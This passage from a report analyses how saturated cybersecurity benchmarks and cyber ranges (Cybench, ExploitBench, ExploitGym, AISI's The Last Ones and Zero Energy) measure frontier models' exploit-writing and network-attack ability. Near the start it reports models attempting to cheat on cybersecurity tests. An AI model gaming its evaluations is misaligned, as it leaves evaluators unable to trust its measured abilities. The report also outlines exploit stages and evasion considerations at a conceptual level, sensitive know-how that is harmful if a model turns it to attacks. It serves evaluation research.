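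Mythos Preview sometimes tries to cheat too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it analysed tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, which did not include Cybench. The rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

In its account of the Cybench runs, Anthropic does not say whether the models had internet access or whether anyone checked for copied solutions. Mythos Preview has found previously unknown weaknesses in real software, so remembering or looking up solutions probably does not explain most of its ability. But some of the 35 successes may have depended on published solutions, so its failure rate on new challenges could be higher than the 8.2% limit.

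As on SWE-Bench Pro, blocking the internet also blocks legitimate research. *CTFusion* (2026) points out that human players normally search for relevant techniques and similar cases, but it treats relying on a write-up of the challenge itself as cheating. Evaluators can keep web access by using live competitions, because nobody has published the solutions yet.

### What Cybench can still measure

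Anthropic considered Cybench saturated when it released Opus 4.6. After testing Mythos Preview, it judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most capable models and began considering whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results. It now puts more weight on tests with real software, such as CyberGym.

The Opus 4.6 results support that judgement. Anthropic's larger set of challenges combines Cybench tasks with harder ones made with outside experts. Across the five categories Anthropic reported, Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49 challenges with 30 attempts at each. It had solved every Cybench task it was given, so the four failures must have come from the other challenges. A harder set of exercises in the same format could therefore still reveal weaknesses that Cybench missed.

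In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the AI security-testing company Armadin, said his company had found public security benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless" by the last quarter of 2025. But Armadin's agents had additional training and help from human experts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored only 82% on Cybench, so the benchmark could still measure progress in general-purpose models then.

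Cybench can still distinguish weaker models from the leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 60%. With about 40 tasks, the 95% margin of error at that level is around 15 points, so Cybench can separate a 60% model from a 90% one but not reliably from a 70% one. It can also help to compare costs when scores are tied. *Beyond Success Rate* still used it for cost comparisons in July 2026.

Cybench is particularly useful for testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because it can show roughly when they reach a level that closed models reached earlier. That timing matters because Anthropic can restrict access to Mythos Preview and monitor how people use it, but a developer loses that control once others have downloaded a model. Low scores are also informative, because a model that often fails when someone has planted a weakness and supplied the files is unlikely to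 succeed regularly against harder real targets, provided that the evaluators tried seriously to draw out the model's full ability.

These comparisons require the same tasks, grader and limits for every model. Opus 4.5 has Cybench scores of 79%, 82% and 89% in three Anthropic cards, so an open-weight model that scored 85% could appear ahead of or behind it, depending on which card the reader used.

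## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: how saturated tests hid a difference

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in the ability to find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, calling it "a watershed moment for security". It gave access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and offered them up to $100 million in free usage to find and fix flaws in important software. Critics thought the company was exaggerating, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of security benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe.

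Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but that its advantage at finding vulnerabilities was unclear. It also gives two reasons why the models had looked alike.

One reason the difference was hidden is that evaluators had tested different versions of Mythos Preview. Some had an early version saved during development, while others had the stronger version that Glasswing partners received on 7 April. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, so critics who relied on those results had read them correctly, but they were judging a different model from the one Anthropic had released. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had called the model a step up over earlier ones, and the lead over GPT-5.5 became clearer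 once the institute tested the April version.

The other reason was saturation. Many of the benchmarks that people used to compare the two models were, like Cybench, close to their maximum.

### Converting scores into ability

Epoch AI's method for combining benchmarks shows how much a few points can hide. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on a single scale, much as chess sites rate both players and puzzles. A model with ability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, has the expected score

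s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a flattened S. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises with ability, and is high when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. Ho and colleagues estimated these numbers by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

Rearranging the formula gives ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D). Since s/(1 − s) is the odds of success, equal gains in ability multiply the odds by the same factor on any one benchmark. The odds are 19 to 1 at 95% and 49 to 1 at 98%, or 2.58 times as high. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 2.58 gives a score of 2.58/3.58, or 72%. Moving from 95% to 98% therefore takes the same gain in ability as moving from 50% to 72%.

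| Score before | Score after the same gain in ability | Extra tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 8.8 |
| 80% | 91% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 96% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 98% | 1.2 |

On a benchmark the size of Cybench, an improvement that would add about nine solved tasks to a mid-range score adds only about one to a score near the top, and a one-task difference could easily be luck.

### Why the assumed ceiling matters

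The formula assumes that a good enough model can score 100%. If some tasks are faulty or impossible, the score has to be divided by the effective ceiling first. For scores near the top, the result depends heavily on that ceiling. The table shows the difference in ability between the two models under three assumptions, with the slope set to 1.

| Assumed ceiling | Models scoring 90% and 92% | Models scoring 50% and 52% |
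|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 93% | 1.12 | 0.09 |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 93% more than quadruples the estimated gap between the two strong models, because the model with 92% is then one point below the maximum and the model with 90% is three points below it. The change hardly affects the other pair.

Epoch AI had to make such an assumption for CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in real software. The model receives a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program but not the repaired version. About 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 95%. It suspects the true ceiling is lower because the instructions do not make clear that the model must use the flaw described, and Anthropic had reported that leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when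 any flaw counts. If so, Epoch AI's calculation understates the differences between models near the top.

ExploitGym, a harder benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities, has a different problem. Each task requires a working exploit, but the benchmark's makers did not check that every vulnerability can be exploited in the required way. They told Epoch AI privately that 60 to 70% probably can, so Epoch AI used a ceiling of 65%, or about 584 tasks. The models scored far below this ceiling, so its imprecision has little effect. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. On the scale in the table, the gap between them is 0.32 with a ceiling of 100%, 0.35 with 65% and 0.39 with 50%. Epoch AI also found that any ceiling of at least 50% gave similar results.

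### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI. The benchmarks include capture-the-flag exercises, attacks on simulated networks and exploit writing. Only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. The index had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

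The intervals overlap, so the index alone does not rule out that the two models were equally far ahead of the trend. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers had exploited.

Mythos Preview scored 100% on SCONE-Bench, which is a problem for this method because no finite ability produces a score of 100% on a logistic curve. The score shows only that the model's ability is well above the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues' original method penalises extreme values, which keeps the estimate finite but makes it depend partly on the size of the penalty.

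### The objection about units

A more basic objection is that the index has no natural unit. Nobody has shown that one point of ability at the bottom of the scale represents as much progress as one point at the top. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that an ability of 2.6 means little by itself. You could add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, and the predicted scores would stay the same.

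Converting the result into months solves this part of the problem, because shifting or stretching the whole scale moves the trend line and the models' scores together. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others can still change the result. In an invented example, the best models had abilities of 1, 2 and 3 at months 0, 6 and 12, and a new model reaches 4.5 at month 14. The straight line through the first three points reaches 4.5 at month 21, so the new model is 7 months ahead.

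Suppose we replace every ability C with 2^C and change the formula to match. The formula then predicts exactly the same benchmark scores, so we cannot use the scores to determine which scale is right. The models also stay in the same order. But a new straight line through the earlier models gives a very different answer.

| Scale | Earlier models | New model | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
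| 2^C | 2, 4, 8 | 22.6 | 28 |
| log₂ C | 0, 1, 1.6 | 2.2 | 2 |

The logistic scale has a reasonable defence. In the example, the earlier models lie on a straight line only on the first scale, so it is the only one on which extending the line makes sense. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best general-purpose models also rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, even though their method used no information about dates. But the trend in the cyber index goes back only to early 2025. A straight line is hard to tell from a gentle curve over such a short period, so "seven months" is best read as "clearly above the recent trend".

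The index also reduces each model's cyber ability to a single number, which hides the different strengths of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### ExploitBench: where GPT-5.5 stopped

The two new exploit benchmarks show the difference much more clearly, without needing a common scale. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each model received the vulnerable source code, a short description and the developers' fix, and had 300 turns to write an exploit with V8's usual defences switched on.

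To exploit a browser engine such as V8, an attacker first has to make the faulty code run, then trigger the bug and use it to gain control over some of the program's memory. V8 confines that memory to a sandbox, so the attacker has to reach memory outside it before taking over the program and running their own code. Lee and Brumley divided this process into 16 stages, each with an automatic check. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader places a random number there and checks whether the exploit can return it. It repeats the check with different memory layouts, so an exploit cannot pass by using an address that worked once.

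The table groups the stages and shows, for each group, how many of the 41 bugs each model got that far on in at least one of three runs.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the bug | 37 | 27 |
| Gains some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 |
| Gets past the sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 |
| Runs code of its own | 18 | 0 |

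If the benchmark had stopped at the first row, both models would have scored 100%. On the second row, which is closest to what CyberGym measures, Claude Mythos Preview scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 66%. On the last row, Mythos Preview scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 0%. The seven other publicly available models in the study also failed to produce a complete exploit.

Different harnesses do not explain the gap. Automatic reminders to keep working raised GPT-5.5's count in the third row from 13 to 22 but did not lead to a complete exploit. With OpenAI's Codex tool, GPT-5.5 completed one exploit, for $17.80. Mythos Preview exploited the same bug in all three runs, at a median cost of $43.

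Although both models were given the same number of turns, Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average and GPT-5.5's cost $51, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about four times as many attempts with GPT-5.5. Those extra attempts might have produced a few more exploits, but allowing more turns per attempt probably would not have, because the weaker models often stopped making progress long before the limit.

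### ExploitGym: a smaller and less even lead

The lead was smaller on ExploitGym. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. A model starts with an input that triggers the bug and has two hours to develop it into an exploit that retrieves a secret flag. An AI judge then checks whether the exploit used the specified vulnerability rather than an easier one.

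| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the flag by any route | 226 | 210 |
| Used the specified vulnerability | 157 | 120 |
| – in ordinary programs | 107 | 71 |
| – in V8 | 38 | 27 |
| – in the Linux kernel | 12 | 22 |
| Still succeeded with standard defences on | 45 | 21 |

The two models solved 91 tasks in common, so Mythos Preview alone solved 66 and GPT-5.5 alone solved 29. Across the 95 tasks that only one model solved, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 19 (1.96 × √95), and the actual difference was 37.

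The size of the lead depends on what counts as success. If success by any route counts, the models were only 16 tasks apart. GPT-5.5 more often switched to a different flaw, which matters to a defender who needs to know how dangerous a particular flaw is but not to an attacker who only wants to get in. The main results come from tests with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues retried the successful tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on more than twice as many as GPT-5.5.

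GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel, which Wang and colleagues regard as the hardest of the three areas. A single ranking with Mythos Preview on top would have misled a security team worried about Linux servers.

The comparison had some flaws. Mythos Preview received extra instructions that the other models did not, and only a Claude model judged its successes. When experts checked a sample of successful runs, they found that this judge had wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated bug. At that rate, it would have credited Mythos Preview with about five tasks too many. The two-hour limit worked against Mythos Preview, which was still finding new exploits at the end of a six-hour test.

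### The new tests are filling up too

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench by 1 September 2026, less than four months after the paper, which is dated 15 May. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70%, so the benchmark can still rank weaker models, but it cannot show whether Astra's successor is better.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was concerned about contamination because the bugs and their fixes had been public for some time. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved full code execution in 39.0% of attempts, while Sol did so in 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

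The drop from 100% to 39% does not measure how much contamination had helped, because the new version also requires exploits to work in official releases of Chrome. Some of its bugs may also be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, while the original benchmark used bugs that were known or strongly suspected to be exploitable. The new results do show that Astra's lead over Sol does not come only from remembering old exploits.

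ExploitGym is not yet saturated. Astra scored 42.4%, compared with 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 30.3% for Sol and 17.5% for Mythos Preview in the original study. If 65% is the right ceiling, Astra solved about two-thirds of the solvable tasks. These scores are in the steep part of the logistic curve, where a difference in ability changes the score most. The newer scores are not strictly comparable with those from the original study, because OpenAI removed the time limit and the benchmark has since shrunk to 869 tasks, which may also have changed the ceiling.

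The older tests leave little room for higher scores. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its September system card because the test was saturated. On the Firefox exploitation test, Mythos Preview ran its own code in 72.4% of attempts and Mythos 5.1 did so in 98.0%. Scores are also rising quickly on CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on it, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 76.3% for the newest model. That page warns that each laboratory's score is based on different tasks, although the benchmark's makers told Epoch AI in June that the results were comparable.

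### Finding vulnerabilities

An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start after that step. When Epoch AI wrote its analysis, it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for automatically testing open-source software. The model gets a fully patched program and a place to feed in data, with no hint of where a flaw might be. It earns 0.2 points for crashing the program and 1 for taking control of it.

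| Model | Found at least a crash | Took control, number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

These results, from Anthropic's September card, show that the three models are almost equal at finding flaws but very different at exploiting them. But 80% may be close to the effective ceiling, because some of the repaired programs may contain no flaw that can cause a crash, and no model could score on those. In June, before these scores levelled off, Mythos Preview scored 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.5%, which suggests that Mythos Preview was a real improvement on at least one recent model.

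Real software provides other evidence. Companies list many of the flaws they discover in a public catalogue called CVE. Epoch AI counted serious entries from 21 large organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) puts the June total at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the announcement. Project Glasswing says it has found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, many of them not yet public.

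Several partners praised the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud division said the model did better than earlier ones, even on some of the company's most thoroughly tested code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but this claim covered several leading models, including OpenAI's. All three companies had received free usage from Anthropic, so they were not neutral judges.

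The rise in reported flaws could also come from more spending on searches. A company that searches its code much harder will find more flaws even with last year's model. Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching, and OpenAI started a similar programme called Daybreak. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is limited evidence, because recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program.

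The partners praised Mythos Preview, but the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. Curl's developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability, and four other reports turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Epoch AI infers that earlier AI was already very good at this work. The result could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find or that Mythos Preview missed some, and one project isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

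Mythos Preview may have helped defenders mainly by wasting less of their time. Both curl's developers and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, noticed that it raised few false alarms. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it. Its partners also found it good at combining minor flaws into a serious attack, so they could see which minor flaws to fix first. For a team that receives more reports than it can read, knowing which flaws are real and serious could matter more than having a longer list of possible ones.

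To separate the model's skill from the spending, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws. FrontierCyber, a newer benchmark that the testing company Irregular released in late June, comes closer to this. It uses current software and devices with no planted flaws, and some of its 226 challenges require the model to find a new vulnerability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group. On Irregular's older exercises in attacking simulated networks, the same two models scored 100% and 94%. A reader who saw only those scores could have concluded, as Anthropic's critics did in the spring, that the models differed little.

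## Simulated network attacks and time horizons at the UK AI Security Institute

Cybench and the exploit benchmarks give a model one target at a time, but an attacker usually has to get through several machines in a row to take over a company's network. AISI built simulated networks to test whether models can carry out a whole attack like this. It also tracks the length of the security tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In 2026 the best models reached the limits of both measurements, and AISI found that small computing budgets had lowered some scores.

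### From exercises to networks

In 2023, many tests of AI models consisted of questions with graded answers. AISI largely skipped these and began with capture-the-flag tasks, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by one of its researchers. It often has only a short time with a model before release, so it needed tests that run automatically. Digital Watch reports in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that AISI's suite grew to 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty.

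A narrow task tests one or two skills in isolation, whereas a cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must complete a long chain of steps, each of which lets it reach the next machine. In AISI's first two ranges, the agent starts with access to the network and does not have to break in.

The range called The Last Ones simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from mapping the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

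AISI counts the steps completed in each attempt and averages them, so it could compare models long before any of them finished. The Last Ones also has nine milestones, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. However, an agent stuck at step 10 gets no credit for later steps it could have done. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers. AISI therefore cautions that this failure does not show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

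### The first complete attacks

Older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early in The Last Ones. The table shows results for newer models, each with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5's average comes from The Decoder, and the other results come from AISI's April post and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI received the newer version of Mythos Preview after its April post.

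| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Average steps, out of 32 | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (first reported as 2) | about 22 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not stated | 3 of 10 |

The early Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 steps in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The early version's advantage therefore came mostly from the three attempts in which it got past the obstacles that stopped the others.

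Each model made ten attempts, so the completion rates are imprecise. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of completing The Last Ones, their results would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was stronger, because no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

### What completion shows

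AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access and told it to attack. This ability is serious because many organisations are slow to install security updates or leave accounts badly protected. It also goes beyond what Cybench can show, because the model had to keep track of its progress and use what it found on one machine to reach the next.

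The same result is much weaker evidence about well-defended networks. AISI built each range with a weak path for the model to find. The ranges had no defenders to shut the model out and few of the defensive tools companies commonly use. The model also wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it had no reason to avoid noisy methods such as trying many passwords.

If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that led a defender to end the attack, an attacker would complete all 32 unnoticed 19% of the time. A model that completes 60% of its attempts on the undefended range would then succeed in about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would succeed in about 43%. We can't determine from the range results which figure is closer, because the range had no defenders. Even a 12% success rate would be useful to a criminal who can attack hundreds of companies.

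AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models. It said it would build ranges with monitoring, endpoint detection (software that looks for suspicious activity on each machine) and people or systems that respond to attacks in real time.

### Zero Energy

AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted route for an attacker. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

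*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows machines and accounts, one each for general business, administration and research. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated endpoint protection. The model starts with a connection to the network and a machine full of security tools, but no account. It has to recover the scrambled password of the administrator in charge of the research systems.

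AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
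|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The range went from unsolved to saturated without an intermediate score. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, though the newer one finished in about a third of the time and at less than half the cost. Twelve successes out of twelve are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 22% on this one network, by the formula used earlier for perfect scores.

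The Zero Energy results show that a model does not need a planted attack path and that common protections do not necessarily stop it, which resolves part of the question left open by The Last Ones. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The range still had no security team and no automatic system that responded to the attack as a whole. Because of technical problems, AISI had to turn off some Windows protections, including one that guards login details, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. Most organisations now rely on the cloud, so some of the models' methods might not work against them. However, real networks often contain old systems and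 forgotten accounts that make attacks easier.

A mistake in the network's router also helped the models. It let them disguise their connections as internal and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. This made the range easier than AISI had intended, but companies make such mistakes too. AISI found one on its own research platform when it asked several leading models to look for weaknesses there. An ordinary user could reach other users' work and data by chaining five steps. One model found the route for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

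Tests by Irregular, another evaluator, suggest that strong defences still matter. It found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion exercises and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. If evasion skill has hardly improved, a security team that watches its network closely may still catch a model with the technical skill to complete the attack. Testing this would require a range like Zero Energy with a team defending it.

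### Estimating a time horizon

AISI's narrow tasks take an expert between a few minutes and 12 hours. AISI uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Over a third of the task lengths come from timing experts, and the rest are experts' estimates.

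To find the horizon, evaluators record how often a model solves each task and fit a curve to the results. A common choice is the logistic curve, the same shape that Epoch AI used for its cyber index. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = 0.8. This happens when (t/h)^b = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

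With h = 4 hours and b = 1, the 80% horizon is one hour. With b = 0.5, success falls more gradually, and the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. The 80% horizon therefore depends on how steep the curve is, which the evaluator can measure only if the model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others.

Models fail some tasks that people finish quickly and solve others that take them hours, so a model with a horizon of 16 minutes cannot necessarily do everything an expert does in 16 minutes. The horizon estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite.

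### When the longest tasks are too easy

By May 2026 the suite had few difficult tasks left. Only six took an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

The table shows how likely models with different horizons would be to solve all six tasks, assuming each takes an expert ten hours and b = 1.

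| True 80% horizon | Chance of solving one ten-hour task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 80% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 94% | 70% |
| 100 hours | 98% | 86% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.8% | 99% |

Six successes are consistent with every horizon in the table. They make very short horizons unlikely but set no upper limit, and the longest horizon fits them best. Repeating the same six tasks would confirm that the successes were not lucky, but would not show performance on a week-long task.

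In practice, a model fails some shorter tasks too, which keeps the fitted horizon finite. But if it fails occasionally on short tasks and never on long ones, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and a small change in the data can greatly shift the point where it crosses 80%. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the newest models' reliability would fall. Its charts therefore give Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 very large upper error bars, and the best estimates for both models are extrapolations.

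The trend up to those models is better supported. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate measurements of software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's trend, but AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up permanently.

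METR's tasks also depend on human completion times. METR (2026) notes that comparing models with people helps predict performance on entirely new tasks, but many benchmarks that do this stop being useful once models get very good. Writing longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing experts on them is slow and expensive. AISI had only a few human times for its six longest tasks.

AISI has kept its suite usable partly by keeping the 2.5-million-token limit. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI could not calculate horizons for the latest models. The limit also makes results comparable over time, but it means a model can fail either because it cannot do the task or because it needs more tokens to finish.

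### Scores that level off because of the budget

Token limits mattered less for older models. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explained that these models often stopped making progress early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake. With higher limits, they mostly used more tokens and still failed. Models released from November 2025 onwards kept solving tasks with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

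Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the 10-million-token limit, those models could not have scored above 92%, however often AISI repeated the test. A larger budget removes this kind of plateau, which looks like the effective ceiling that faulty tasks produce.

Extra attempts do not always help. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts with 10 million tokens each would therefore probably all have failed, while a single attempt with 100 million might have succeeded. An evaluator who saw the ten failures could easily conclude that the model was unable to complete the attack.

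In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* linked the number of tokens a task needs to how long it takes a person. Across 78 of AISI's own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, models used thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute and millions for an hour's work, and would need billions for a week's work. A task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first, which determine a strong model's time horizon. Token use varies widely between individual tasks, however. Mythos Preview, for example, solved all six of AISI's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens.

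The budget had a large effect on AISI's estimates. The doubling times in the last row, for models from the past year, come from The Decoder's article on the same study.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| 80% horizon, best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Doubling time | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

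Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low token limit hides part of the improvement from one generation to the next. The direction of this effect is clear, but the 14-hour figure is uncertain. It is longer than the longest task in the suite AISI described in May, so it probably relies on extrapolation. AISI also used a penalised fit, so the size of the penalty can affect the estimate, as it can in Epoch AI's index.

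The two-hour figure also seems low given that GPT-5.5 succeeded on five of the six longest tasks with the same token limit. Failures on shorter tasks may have lowered the fitted curve, or AISI may have changed its tasks or method between May and July. Neither horizon is a cut-off beyond which the models fail.

### Choosing a budget

A test of what an attacker could do should allow at least as many tokens as an attacker could afford. In AISI's March tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A criminal could easily pay that, so a score at 2.5 million tokens is a poor guide to the risk. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

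On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks, this cost first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts have time to finish. It later rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but an attacker after a valuable target may be willing to spend far more.

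More tokens do not help on every kind of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and security. On the medical benchmark, HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an exploit. According to METR's note, the plain score is sufficient when a larger budget makes no difference. Otherwise, evaluators should show how the score changes with the budget, and treat the final score as a minimum if scores are still rising when they stop.

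Measuring that whole curve takes many tokens. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per run, for a total of up to 26.75 billion tokens per model. The researchers found that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Routine comparisons could therefore use far fewer tokens, but the short runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a model could solve.

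## Saturated tests in decisions about dangerous capabilities

AI developers also use tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Until recently, much of the evidence that a model was below a threshold came from tests it had failed, but the leading models now pass most of those tests.

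### What the thresholds cover

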